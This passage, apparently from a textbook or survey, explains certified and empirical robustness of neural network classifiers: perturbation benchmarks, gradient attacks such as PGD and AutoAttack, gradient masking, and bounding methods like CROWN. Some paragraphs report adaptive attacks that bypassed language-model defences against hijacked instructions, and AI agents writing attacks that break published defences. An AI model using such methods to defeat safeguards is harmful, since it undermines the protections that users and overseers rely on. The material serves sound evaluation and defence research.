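### Camera motion, sheared digits and rephrased sentences

Many realistic changes are not small in any of these distances. If a camera turns slightly, almost every pixel near an edge in the picture may change a lot, yet the scene is the same. Ladner and colleagues describe several benchmarks from the VNN-COMP competition that define perturbations by the cause of the change instead of its size.

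MetaRoom covers camera motion in indoor robotics. It represents scanned rooms as dense clouds of points, which can be used to calculate what a camera would see from any position. The network sorts these pictures into 20 classes, and the question is whether the class stays the same when the camera moves along one axis or rotates about another. The permitted motions are tiny, for example 0.01 mm or 0.00025°.

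For the competition, the creators turned each motion into a lower and an upper limit for every pixel. These limits define a box containing every picture the camera would see during the motion, so a proof for the box also covers the motion. The box also contains pictures that no camera position produces, because one pixel can take its highest value while its neighbour takes a value from a different moment. A counterexample in the box may therefore be physically impossible, and some true claims about camera motion cannot be proved using the box.

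The distribution-shift benchmark uses a neural network to define the changes. This generative model takes a handwritten digit and a short list of numbers that describes a distortion, in this case a shear (a sideways slant), and outputs the distorted digit, which a classifier then labels. The benchmark joins the two networks into one and lets the list vary within a ball, so standard verifiers can treat it as an ordinary problem with a few inputs. A proof covers every image that the generator can produce from that ball. It doesn't show that these images include every slanted digit, which depends on how well the generator learned to slant digits.

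Perturbations are harder to define for text because a word can't be changed by a small numerical amount. The safeNLP benchmark starts with sentences from two collections, one about people asking a chatbot whether it is human and the other about requests for medical advice. It includes variants of each sentence, made by changing characters, replacing words and having a language model rephrase the whole sentence. Another language model turns each variant into an *embedding*, a list of 30 numbers that represents its meaning. A small classifier must then give the correct class everywhere in the smallest box that contains the embeddings of all the variants of one sentence. The benchmark has 1,080 such problems.

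A rephrasing that nobody thought of may have an embedding outside the box, and most points inside the box probably correspond to no sentence. The certificate applies only to the box, so how well it reflects the meaning of the sentence depends on the sample of variants. All three benchmarks share this limitation to some extent. They describe realistic changes better than a distance does, but each relies on a model of those changes that nobody has proved correct.

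### When the radius is large enough to change the true class

Requiring the network to output y everywhere in S makes sense only if y is the correct label everywhere in S. If the radius is too large, S includes images with a different correct label, and a network that meets the condition misclassifies them.

In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020), Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues tested whether published radii are too large. They looked for small changes to MNIST digits that alter what a person sees but not what the network predicts. Given a test digit, their program found the closest training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and altered the test digit towards it within the permitted limit. They made 100 images this way for each setting. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image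 editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then classified 100 digits each, half of them unmodified. The researchers counted an alteration as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a class other than the original label.

| Largest change allowed | Class changed, automatic | Class changed, by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

None of the unmodified digits changed class. Everyone gave the same answer for 98 of 100, and over 90% agreed on the other two.

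They then ran a network with a proven accuracy of at least 87% on the test set for changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 automatically generated images at that limit, its predictions matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched what people saw only 63% of the time. On the handmade images, they matched what people saw only 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it used the original labels, which were no longer the right class for many of these images.

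Tramèr and colleagues found that robust training makes this kind of error more common. When people saw a new class in an image perturbed to the 0.4 limit, an undefended network also predicted the new class 51% of the time, while the five robust networks did so between 8% and 27% of the time. Even training for radii below 0.1 had some effect. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, but the networks trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

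Ordinary test scores do not reveal the problem because MNIST digits are clean and centred, and ambiguous ones are rare. A network can use features that predict the class in the dataset but do not define it. For example, the number of bright pixels is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST, and changes of up to 0.4 barely affect that number.

A better distance would solve this in principle, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding one is as hard as the original task. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, one could classify any new image perfectly by copying the label of its nearest example. Under any simpler distance, some harmless changes are larger than some changes that alter the class, so every radius either excludes some harmless changes or includes some that alter the class.

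Researchers can certify unusually large radii on MNIST. The radii used for colour photographs are much smaller, but there is evidence that even these allow some perturbations that change the correct label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust CIFAR-10 network at the standard limit of 8/255 and showed people the images that fooled it. They estimate that about 10% of the attacked images no longer fit their original label, so people would also score only about 90%. The figure is rough, because the study was small and some CIFAR-10 photographs are hard to recognise even unaltered. If it is about right, a network with a certified accuracy well above 90% at 8/255 would have to misclassify some of the images in its perturbation sets.

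### Limits set by overlapping classes

A radius can also be too large for any network to satisfy. Leino and colleagues prove that if a network is robust at radius ε at two inputs and predicts different classes for them, the inputs are more than 2ε apart. Otherwise the network would have to predict both classes at the point halfway between them. Anyone can use this to check a proposed radius against a dataset before training a network, because two images with different labels that are at most 2ε apart cannot both count as successes. If the radius bounds the change to each pixel value, and those values range from 0 to 1, the radius must be below 0.5, since at 0.5 every image can be changed into the same uniform grey.

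When two classes touch, a classifier can label every input correctly and still not be robust at some of them. Suppose an input is a single brightness value, all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, and the true class is "dark" below 0.5 and "bright" above. A classifier that switches at 0.5 is always right, but at a radius of 0.1 it is not robust for inputs between 0.4 and 0.6, which are 20% of the total. Moving the switch to 0.6 makes it robust at all the dark inputs, but the bright ones between 0.5 and 0.7 are then either misclassified or not robust. These are also 20% of the total, and no classifier can be both correct and robust on more than 80% of inputs in this example.

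Zhang and Sun (2024), in *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors*, extend this reasoning to real datasets. The *Bayes error* is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, and it is above zero when the same input can belong to more than one class. They argue that requiring robustness extends each input's label to its neighbours, which blurs each class over the width of the perturbation set. They prove that this blurring never reduces the Bayes error. They then use the blurred classes to calculate an upper limit on certified accuracy, and this limit falls as the radius grows.

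On Moons, an artificial dataset of two interlocking crescents, the limit was 85.72%, and a network trained for certification reached 84.24%. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, the limit was 67.49%, and the best published result in 2023 was 62.84%. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) lists earlier proofs of the same kind, showing that the lowest possible robust error rises as the classes move closer together.

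The limit for Moons is well founded because formulas define the two crescents. The limit for CIFAR-10 is much less certain because nobody knows the true distribution of photographs. Zhang and Sun estimated it from the images in the dataset, and estimates in 3,072 dimensions are crude. Recent results are also close to the supposed limit of 67.49%. Ladner and colleagues report a network with a certified accuracy of 66.04% at 2/255, and the verifier ran out of time on another 6.58% of the test images. If more than about a fifth of those images are robust, the network already exceeds the supposed limit.

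Some researchers object that real classes hardly overlap, in which case the true limit would be much higher. Zhang and Sun reply that when several people relabelled CIFAR-10 images, more than a third of the images did not get the same label from everyone. This is good evidence that some uncertainty exists, but it doesn't show how much, since one person's mistake can make a picture count as uncertain.

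Zhang and Sun also tried a stricter requirement, that the network give each neighbouring input its own correct class instead of the label of the original. This is closer to what a user wants, and it would have exposed the errors that Tramèr and colleagues found. Certified accuracy fell from 73.78% to 41.66% on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, and almost to zero on Moons. The Moons result suggests that the requirement is too strict for overlapping classes, where no single answer is always right. Checking the requirement also takes the correct class of every altered input, which is rarely available, so published certificates use the original's label for every altered input.

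A more helpful relaxation is *probabilistic robustness*, which requires the network to be right on most of the perturbation set instead of all of it. According to *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024), overlapping classes also limit probabilistic robustness, but only as much as they would limit full robustness at a much smaller radius. However, a few adversarial examples may remain in the set, and an attacker would search for them.

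## Trying to break the input with an attack

An attack is the first thing to run once the label, the perturbation set and the radius are fixed. If it succeeds even once, the network is not robust at x and there is no need to attempt a proof. Attacks also take little computation compared with exact proofs, whose running time can grow exponentially with the number of units. In the Euclidean tests in *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026), AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, used at most 7,566 passes through the network per image.

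### Projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the most popular attack, according to Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). PGD changes the input in small steps, each meant to bring the network closer to an error.

The attacker first picks a *loss*, a number that rises as the label's score falls relative to the other classes' scores. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p_y, where p_y is the softmax confidence in the label. The attacker then computes the *gradient* of the loss, which lists how fast the loss changes as each input value increases. This takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

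When the limit is on the largest change, every input value moves by the same amount η, up where its entry in the gradient is positive and down where it is negative. The size of the entry doesn't matter, because moving one value uses up none of the allowance of the others. If the step leaves the perturbation set S, the program moves the result to the nearest permitted input, which is the projection in the attack's name. In symbols, with x(k) for the input after k steps, L for the loss and P for the projection:

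x(k+1) = P( x(k) + η × sign of the gradient of L at x(k) )

Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.95, the radius is 0.1 and η is 0.04. The pixel may take values from 0.85 to 1, since brightness cannot exceed 1. If the gradient stays positive, the first step takes the pixel to 0.99. The second takes it to 1.03, and the projection cuts this back to 1.

The attack on the panda picture took only one such step. More steps usually help because units switch on and off as the input changes, which changes the best direction. But the search can still end at a point where no small step raises the loss, even though the loss is higher elsewhere in S. Attackers therefore repeat the search from several random points in S, a method called random restarts. They can also target one competing class j at a time by using its margin m_j as the loss.

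### Attacking the small network

At a radius of 0.12, the small network is not robust. Class C reaches a margin of 0.02 at the corner (0.12, 0.12), so an attack has something to find. The margin of C is

m_C = ReLU(x1 + x2) − 0.22

Suppose the attack aims at C and starts at the original input, (0, 0). The sum x1 + x2 is zero there, which is where ReLU bends, so the derivative is undefined. Common software sets it to 0. Both entries of the gradient are then 0, so the attack doesn't move, and the margin stays at −0.22 no matter how many steps it runs. If the software used 1 instead, the same attack would go straight to the corner and succeed.

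A random start often avoids the problem. With a step of 0.03, an attack that starts at (0.03, 0.01) proceeds as follows:

| Step | Input | Margin of C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.03, 0.01) | −0.18 |
| 1 | (0.06, 0.04) | −0.12 |
| 2 | (0.09, 0.07) | −0.06 |
| 3 | (0.12, 0.10) | 0 |
| 4 | (0.12, 0.12) | 0.02 |

The third step only produces a tie, which is resolved in favour of the label. In the fourth step, the projection keeps x1 at 0.12 while x2 rises, and C gets the highest score.

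This works from every starting point where x1 + x2 is positive. Where the sum is negative, z1 is off, the gradient is zero and the attack is stuck at −0.22 again. Each case covers half of the square, so a random start fails with probability 1/2. The probability that k independent restarts all fail is 1/2ᵏ, which is about 3% for five restarts and about 0.1% for ten.

The attack's success also depends on which class it targets. Suppose it always raises the margin of whichever competing class is currently ahead, instead of always targeting C. Starting from (0.08, 0.02), where B scores 0.16 and C scores 0.13, it targets B. Raising x1 raises B's score, but x2's contributions to that score cancel there, so the attack ends at (0.12, 0.02) with B still 0.01 short of the label. An attack targeting C would have succeeded from the same starting point. Over the whole square, the attack on the leading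 class succeeds from about 31% of starting points, compared with 50% for the attack on C.

### What a failed attack shows

A failed attack gives only a lower bound on the worst-case margin. The attack from (0, 0) shows that M_C is at least −0.22, which is almost useless, since M_C is 0.02. The failure isn't even weak evidence of robustness, because this attack would have returned −0.22 at any radius, whether or not an adversarial example existed.

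Ten failed restarts would be strong evidence of robustness for the small network, but only because we can work out that each restart has an even chance of finding an error if there is one. If only one starting point in a thousand led to an error, ten restarts would miss it 99% of the time. Nobody knows this proportion for a real network, but it can be small, since the handwritten eight survived ten random starts even though it was breakable.

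Li and colleagues note that an attack guaranteed to find an adversarial example whenever one exists would be a complete verifier, because failing to find one would prove that none exists. No practical attack has this guarantee.

### Misleading gradients

In the small network, the gradient vanishes because a unit is off. In published defences, the gradient has often vanished for other reasons, which makes the network look robust to any attack that relies on the gradient.

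One cause is the cross-entropy loss itself. Its gradient is

(p_y − 1) × (gradient of f_y) + the sum over competing classes j of p_j × (gradient of f_j)

When the network is very confident, p_y is close to 1 and every other p_j is close to 0, so every term is tiny. Suppose the label's score is 10 higher than the only competing class's score. The competing class has a confidence of about 0.00005, which is small but usable. If we multiply all scores by 100, the gap becomes 1,000, and the computer rounds the confidence to exactly 0. The gradient is then zero everywhere nearby. Multiplying the scores doesn't change the predictions or the adversarial examples, but PGD can no longer find those examples.

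Croce and Hein found that a published CIFAR-10 defence had a gradient of zero for almost every input value, so 100 steps of PGD achieved little. When they divided the scores by a constant, which cannot change any prediction, the same attack broke many more images.

The margin of the leading competing class is a safer loss because it involves no softmax, but it still depends on the scale of the scores. Croce and Hein therefore divide it by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and call the result the difference of logits ratio, or DLR ("logit" is another word for score). At (0, 0), the small network's scores are 0.25, 0.03 and 0, so the DLR is −0.22/0.25 = −0.88. It stays at −0.88 if we multiply all three scores by a thousand.

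The choice of loss considerably affects how robust a network appears. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models with PGD at several fixed step sizes. At the best of these step sizes, the average share of surviving images was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the margin and 50.47% with DLR. Cross-entropy therefore made the same models look more than four percentage points more robust. The margin and DLR were about equal on average, but on individual models the margin was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better.

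Another cause is a step in the defence that has no useful derivative. If a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero. An attacker can get around this by keeping the rounding when computing the scores but leaving it out when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but it is often good enough. If a defence adds randomness, the gradient changes from one run to the next, but an attacker can average it over many runs.

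Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) name such gradients in *AutoAdvExBench* as the most common reason for incorrect claims of robustness. In their account, an expert first reproduces the defence's predictions, then obtains a gradient, then takes a single step to see whether the gradient points towards errors, and only then runs the full attack. On the small network, the single-step check would reveal the problem with the attack from (0, 0), because the step would leave the input unchanged.

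### AutoAttack

Researchers who test their own defence have to choose a loss, a step size and a number of restarts, and a poor choice makes the defence look stronger than it is. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack removes these choices by running four attacks in sequence with the same settings for every network. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

| Attack | What it does | Setting |
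|---|---|---|
| APGD-CE | Raises the cross-entropy loss | One run of 100 steps |
| Targeted APGD-DLR | Raises a version of DLR for one chosen class | Nine target classes, 100 steps each |
| Targeted FAB | Looks for the nearest misclassified input | Nine target classes, 100 steps each |
| Square Attack | Tries random changes and keeps those that help | One run of 5,000 queries |

APGD is PGD with an automatic step size. It starts with steps of 2ε, large enough to cross the whole perturbation set, and checks its progress at fixed points, the first after 22% of the steps. If fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and continues from the best input found so far. It also halves the step size if the best loss has stopped improving. The attack therefore searches widely at first and more locally later. With cross-entropy, it beat the best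 of six versions of ordinary PGD on 32 of the 43 models above, compared with 37 for the margin loss and 35 for DLR. The average gain was only one or two percentage points, so the automatic step size matters less than the loss.

Square Attack uses no gradients, so it can succeed where a zero gradient gives the other attacks no direction to follow. In the small network, the gradient at (0, 0) is zero, but a random jump from there to (0.05, 0.05) raises C's score from 0.03 to 0.13, which a search can detect by comparing scores.

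Nine target classes cover every competing class on CIFAR-10 but only 9 of the 999 on ImageNet. Limiting the targets is a reasonable way to save computation, but the class that could overtake the label may have a low score at the original input and so may not be targeted.

Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, but don't claim it is the strongest possible attack. An *adaptive* attack, which is designed for one particular defence, can often do better.

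### Defences that later attacks broke

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke most of the defences they examined in 2018. Other researchers then knew they had to test against stronger attacks, but many later claims of robustness were also wrong.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most of them recent work at leading conferences. In all but two cases, the robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 classifiers it was more than 10% lower. AutoAttack is a general-purpose attack that was not designed for any of these defences, yet it found errors that the original tests had missed.

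In the same year, Tramèr and several co-workers used adaptive attacks to break thirteen defences. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks on AI agents, the designers had already tested these defences with adaptive attacks of their own. This is more troubling than the 2018 record, because the designers had followed the accepted advice. The quality of an adaptive test depends on the attack its designer thinks of, and people who have just built a defence may not be the best at imagining how it fails.

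By 2025, Carlini and colleagues had counted over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later work showed to be ineffective. This count can't be read as a failure rate, because attackers tend to pick defences that look weak, which makes the record look worse than a random sample would. But many failures probably also go unrecorded, since the research community rarely considers an attack on a single defence worth publishing.

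The same thing has since happened with language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini, Sitawarin et al., 2025) describes attacks that bypassed 12 defences against harmful or hijacked instructions. The attacks had success rates above 90% against most of these defences, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero.

### Attacks written by AI agents

Finding an adaptive attack has required an expert, and there are far more defences than experts with time to attack them. Carlini and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find these attacks. They collected 51 implementations of image defences from 46 research papers and added 24 simplified ones that Google had written as course exercises. The agent received the code, 1,000 images and a limit on the size of any change, and had to write a program that altered the images. It succeeded if the defence's accuracy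 fell below half its original value.

The agent worked through the expert's four checks in order. The best model on the research code, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reproduced the predictions of 31 of the 51 defences and obtained a gradient for 22. Its single-step attack worked on 13 and its full attack on 11, or about 21%. Most of its failures therefore came before the attack, when it had to get someone else's code to run and make it differentiable. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of the TensorFlow library, but these are probably no more robust than the others. The agents failed on them because they kept calling functions that this version doesn't have.

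In one case, the agent replaced a step that had no derivative with an invented gradient that added up the pixel values. The attack ran without an error but had no useful direction to follow. People make similar mistakes. A tester who sees only the final percentage cannot tell such a failure from a strong defence.

Results improved quickly. In the July 2025 version of the paper, four months after the first, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defences and 79% of the exercises. A combination of several agents broke 37% and 87%. Models have become much better at programming since then, so today's agents would probably do better still. For the models in the first version, the attacks cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence.

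A coding agent can also invent general attack methods instead of attacking one defence. In *Claudini* (2026), such an agent wrote algorithms for attacking language models that outperformed more than 30 existing ones. The paper proposes that attacks by agents should become the minimum test for any new defence. The proposal seems right for image classifiers as well, since a few dollars is a small price for an adaptive test by someone other than the designer. A figure for robust accuracy can also go out of date faster than before, because agents can invent stronger attacks than those used to measure it.

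### RobustBench and the case for attacks

Despite this record, attacks are the only way to test many of the networks in use. They work on any classifier you can run, whatever its size or design, and Square Attack needs only the classifier's output scores. When Li and colleagues surveyed exact verification in 2020, it could handle only networks up to the size used for CIFAR-10.

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, tests every entry with AutoAttack. It also invites adaptive attacks from outsiders, and aims to show the lowest robust accuracy that anyone has found for each model. Its organisers argue that a standard test can be accurate in most cases if the ranking restricts the kinds of model it accepts. Bunzel compiled its results in July 2026 for four combinations of dataset and limit. (CIFAR-100 is similar to CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.)

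| Dataset and limit | Models | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy of the best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, largest change 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, largest change 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, largest change 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

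The newest model in the ranking is from 2024, so the best results have stood for about two years. That may be because the models are hard to break, or because fewer people are trying.

The best model in all four rows uses *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that takes an adversarially trained network and resets internal values close to their average to exactly that average. Small changes to these values then have no effect, which removes some of what an attacker could exploit. Resetting them also removes their gradient, so the method might only make the network harder to attack, not more robust. Its designers built an adaptive attack that tries to avoid the reset values, and tested it on a small CIFAR-10 network. The attack was stronger than ordinary PGD, but most of the benefit seems to have remained, since they still describe the gain as significant. This is encouraging, but the designers ran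 the test themselves on a small network, and that kind of evidence proved unreliable for the thirteen defences of 2020.

For other models, there is independent evidence that AutoAttack's results are fairly stable. Scionis and colleagues compared it with a large pool of newer attacks on 30 robust models, using 1,000 images for each model. Every attack in the pool looks for the smallest change that causes an error, so one run gives a result for every radius. For each image, the researchers took the smallest change that any attack in the pool found. They then scored AutoAttack by how close it came to this combined result over the range of radii, with 100% meaning it did equally well.

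When the limit was on the largest change, AutoAttack scored between 98.3% and 99.9%, so six years of further work on attacks had found little that it missed. It scored slightly lower under Euclidean distance, including 93.7% on one ImageNet model. The researchers also built their own combinations of attacks and tested them on 13 models not used for tuning. With up to 12,000 passes per image, the combinations did at least as well as AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 models for the largest change and on 12 for Euclidean distance.

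Scionis and colleagues stress that when AutoAttack fails to break a model, that alone doesn't show whether the defence is strong or the attack is weak. Their own scores have a milder version of this problem, because they compare attacks only with each other. All the attacks in the pool follow gradients, so a model that hides its gradients well could defeat them all and AutoAttack would still score near 100%. None of the 30 models uses MeanSparse, so the comparison doesn't cover the top entries in the ranking. It also covers models whose designers were trying to make them robust, but someone who wants to deceive a tester can build a network with errors that attacks are very unlikely to find.

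## Proving an upper bound on the margin

When every attack on an input fails, the next step is to prove an upper bound L_j on each worst-case margin M_j. Most methods do this by solving an easier problem, a *relaxation*, whose answer is never below M_j.

### Allowing more activations than the network can produce

In the optimisation problem for M_j, the ReLU equations allow only the combinations of input values and unit outputs that the network can produce. A relaxation replaces these equations with looser conditions that allow all of these combinations and some that the network cannot produce. The maximum cannot fall as a result, because the combination that gave the old maximum is still allowed.

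If the relaxed maximum is positive, the combination that produced it may be impossible, so the input stays undecided. It is hard to find conditions that are simple enough to optimise over but exclude most impossible combinations.

Class B of the small network is a good test of bounding methods. Its score is z1 + z2, where z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), and each coordinate lies between −0.1 and 0.1. The maximum of this score is 0.2 and the label's score is always 0.25, so a method certifies B if it proves an upper bound of at most 0.25 on B's score.

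### Interval arithmetic

The simplest relaxation keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each unit. Suppose a unit computes the sum s = w · h + b, and each of its inputs h_i lies between l_i and u_i. The sum is highest when inputs with positive weights are at their upper limits and inputs with negative weights are at their lower limits:

highest s = b + (sum of w_i u_i over positive w_i) + (sum of w_i l_i over negative w_i)

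Swapping l and u gives the lowest s. ReLU never falls when its input rises, so the unit's output lies between ReLU(lowest s) and ReLU(highest s). These outputs are the inputs of the next layer, so the calculation repeats for each layer up to the scores. The final step subtracts the label's weights from the competing class's weights before applying the formula, so a hidden unit that raises both scores equally does not affect the bound.

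In the small network, x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so z1 and z2 lie between 0 and 0.2. The score of B is therefore at most 0.4, which gives L_B = 0.4 − 0.25 = 0.15 and no certificate. Inside the square, z1 reaches 0.2 only if x2 = 0.1, and z2 reaches 0.2 only if x2 = −0.1, so they cannot both be 0.2 at the same input. Intervals cannot exclude this combination because they contain no information about which input produced each limit.

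The same intervals certify class C. Its score is z1 + 0.03, which is at most 0.23, so L_C = −0.02, which equals the true worst-case margin M_C. Class C comes closer to winning than B, whose worst-case margin is −0.05, but C is easier to certify because its bound depends on only one unit, and the interval for that unit is exact. The bound for B adds the maxima of two units, which reach those maxima at different corners.

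Interval arithmetic takes about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network. In deep networks the limits tend to become very wide because each layer starts from the previous layer's overestimates.

### The triangle relaxation

A tighter relaxation also keeps the link between a unit's sum s and its output z. Let l and u now be the limits on s. If u ≤ 0, the unit is always off and z = 0. If l ≥ 0, it is always on and z = s. Both cases are exact. If l is negative and u is positive, the unit is *unstable*, and the relaxation requires

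z ≥ 0, z ≥ s, and z ≤ u(s − l)/(u − l)

The last condition keeps z on or below the straight line that joins the two ends of the ReLU graph. On a plot of z against s, the three conditions enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The overestimate is largest at s = 0, where the true output is 0 but the triangle allows values up to −lu/(u − l). All the conditions are linear, so finding the maximum is a linear program, which standard software solves reliably.

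Both units of the small network have l = −0.2 and u = 0.2, so their upper lines are

z1 ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 0.1

z2 ≤ (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.1

Adding these cancels x2, so the score of B is at most x1 + 0.2, which is at most 0.3. The linear program attains this value at the input (0.1, 0) with z1 = z2 = 0.15, but each unit in the real network outputs 0.1 at that input. The margin bound is L_B = 0.05, which is better than the interval bound but still doesn't certify B.

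If all units are stable, the triangle relaxation is exact, but interval bounds may still be loose. For example, around the input (0.5, 0), both sums stay between 0.3 and 0.7, so both units are always on and z1 + z2 equals 2x1, which is at most 1.2. The linear program gives this maximum, while interval bounds give 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4.

The quality of the linear bound therefore depends on how many units are unstable. Raghunathan and colleagues compared two digit classifiers with 500 hidden units. The bound certified most digits for the network trained to make it tight, where about 20% of the units were unstable for a typical input. It certified almost none for the other network, which was trained with a different certificate and had 75% of its units unstable.

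### Backward linear bounds: Fast-Lin, CROWN and α-CROWN

Solving a linear program for each image is slow. Raghunathan and colleagues needed about five minutes per digit in 2018. Most current verifiers use a shortcut that replaces each unstable unit with one upper line and one lower line, so that they no longer need a solver. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain the procedure in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial on the verifier that uses it. They bound a quantity from below. For an upper bound on the margin, the steps are:

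1. Write the margin as a weighted sum of the outputs of the last hidden layer, plus a constant.
2. Replace each unit that has a positive weight with its upper line, and each unit that has a negative weight with its lower line. The result is never below the margin.
3. Write each sum s in terms of the outputs of the previous layer, and collect the terms.
4. Repeat until only the input values remain.

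The result is a linear function g · x′ + c that is at least as large as the margin for every altered input x′. If each input value can change by up to ε, the maximum of this function is

g · x + ε(|g_1| + |g_2| + …) + c

For a Euclidean limit, the square root of g_1² + g_2² + … replaces the sum in brackets. For class B, these steps are the calculation above, which led to x1 + 0.2. The procedure works backwards from the margin, so it collects the terms in x2, which cancel. Intervals are computed forwards, and the information about how these terms depend on x2 is lost at the first layer.

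The lower line leaves a choice. Any line z ≥ αs with α between 0 and 1 is valid for an unstable unit. Suppose the small network had another competing class with the score z1 − z2. Combining the upper line for z1 with the lower line for z2 gives

z1 − z2 ≤ (0.5 − α)x1 + (0.5 + α)x2 + 0.1

With α = 1, the maximum over the square is 0.3. With any α up to 0.5, it is 0.2, which is the true maximum.

Fast-Lin (2018) makes the lower line parallel to the upper one, so α = u/(u − l). For each unit, CROWN (2018) sets α to 1 if u > −l and to 0 otherwise. α-CROWN (2021) starts from slopes chosen this way and improves them all by gradient steps. Since every α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, the program can stop after any number of steps.

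The lines also require limits l and u for every hidden unit, and tighter limits give smaller triangles. Intervals can provide these limits, but running the backward procedure on each unit as though it were the output gives tighter ones. According to Li and colleagues, one backward pass takes about as much computation as a gradient.

The shortcut is faster but gives somewhat looser bounds. On an adversarially trained digit classifier with a Euclidean radius of 1, Chiu and Zhang certified 20.9% of images with linear bounds by solving a full linear program, plus further linear programs to find the limits of every hidden unit. This took 8 seconds per image. On the same images, CROWN took 12 milliseconds each and certified 4.5%.

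### From ReLU to a matrix program

Raghunathan and colleagues start from an exact description of ReLU. The output z of a unit with sum s is the only number that satisfies

z(z − s) = 0, z ≥ s, and z ≥ 0

The equation forces z to be either 0 or s, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. Limits on an input value can also take this form. The value x_i lies between l_i and u_i exactly when (x_i − l_i)(x_i − u_i) ≤ 0, which rearranges to

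x_i² ≤ (l_i + u_i)x_i − l_i u_i

In the small network, this becomes x1² ≤ 0.01 and x2² ≤ 0.01.

All these conditions contain only single variables and products of two variables. The next step is to give each product a variable of its own. List the quantities of the small network as v = (1, x1, x2, z1, z2), and let P be the 5 × 5 table of all their products. Write P[ab] for the entry that represents a × b, and P[a] for the entry that represents a × 1. The problem for class B is then to maximise P[z1] + P[z2] subject to

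P[1] = 1, P[x1x1] ≤ 0.01, P[x2x2] ≤ 0.01

P[z1] ≥ 0, P[z1] ≥ P[x1] + P[x2], P[z1z1] = P[x1z1] + P[x2z1]

P[z2] ≥ 0, P[z2] ≥ P[x1] − P[x2], P[z2z2] = P[x1z2] − P[x2z2]

These conditions are linear in the entries of P. The only difficult condition is that the entries must be the pairwise products of five numbers. The relaxation requires only that P be *positive semidefinite*, which means that its entries are the pairwise dot products of five vectors. Ordinary numbers are the special case in which all the vectors lie along one line. The weaker condition makes the set of allowed P convex, and the result is a *semidefinite program*, for which there are algorithms that find the global maximum.

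For any network with one hidden layer, weight matrix W and no biases, the program is

maximise c · P[z]

subject to P[z] ≥ 0, P[z] ≥ W P[x], diag(P[zzᵀ]) = diag(W P[xzᵀ]),

diag(P[xxᵀ]) ≤ (l + u) ⊙ P[x] − l ⊙ u, P[1] = 1, and P positive semidefinite

Here c is the competing class's weights minus the label's, diag takes the diagonal entries of a matrix, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Any constant in the margin is added afterwards. For deeper networks, P also includes the units of the other layers, and the ReLU conditions and the limits on squares repeat for each layer. The limits on squares use lower and upper limits for the hidden units, which Raghunathan and colleagues took from interval arithmetic. When they left these limits out, the program failed to certify more than 90% of test digits.

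### The semidefinite bound for class B

To solve the program for class B by hand, we can treat x1, x2, z1 and z2 as vectors and let a unit vector e stand for the number 1. A variable's value is then the dot product of its vector with e, and the squared length of its vector stands for the variable's square.

Consider one unit with sum vector s. The condition z · (z − s) = 0 places z on a sphere with centre s/2 and radius |s|/2, where |s| is the length of s. The value of z is therefore at most

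z · e ≤ (s · e + |s|)/2

The two sum vectors are x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. Adding the two bounds gives

z1 · e + z2 · e ≤ x1 · e + (|x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2|)/2

The vectors x1 and x2 have length at most 0.1, so the first term on the right is at most 0.1. For the second term, the parallelogram law gives

|x1 + x2|² + |x1 − x2|² = 2|x1|² + 2|x2|² ≤ 0.04

If the squares of two lengths add up to at most 0.04, the lengths add up to at most √(2 × 0.04), or about 0.283, and half of that is about 0.141. The score of B is therefore at most (1 + √2) × 0.1, or about 0.241, and L_B is about −0.009. This certifies class B and, together with the interval bound for C, certifies the network at this input.

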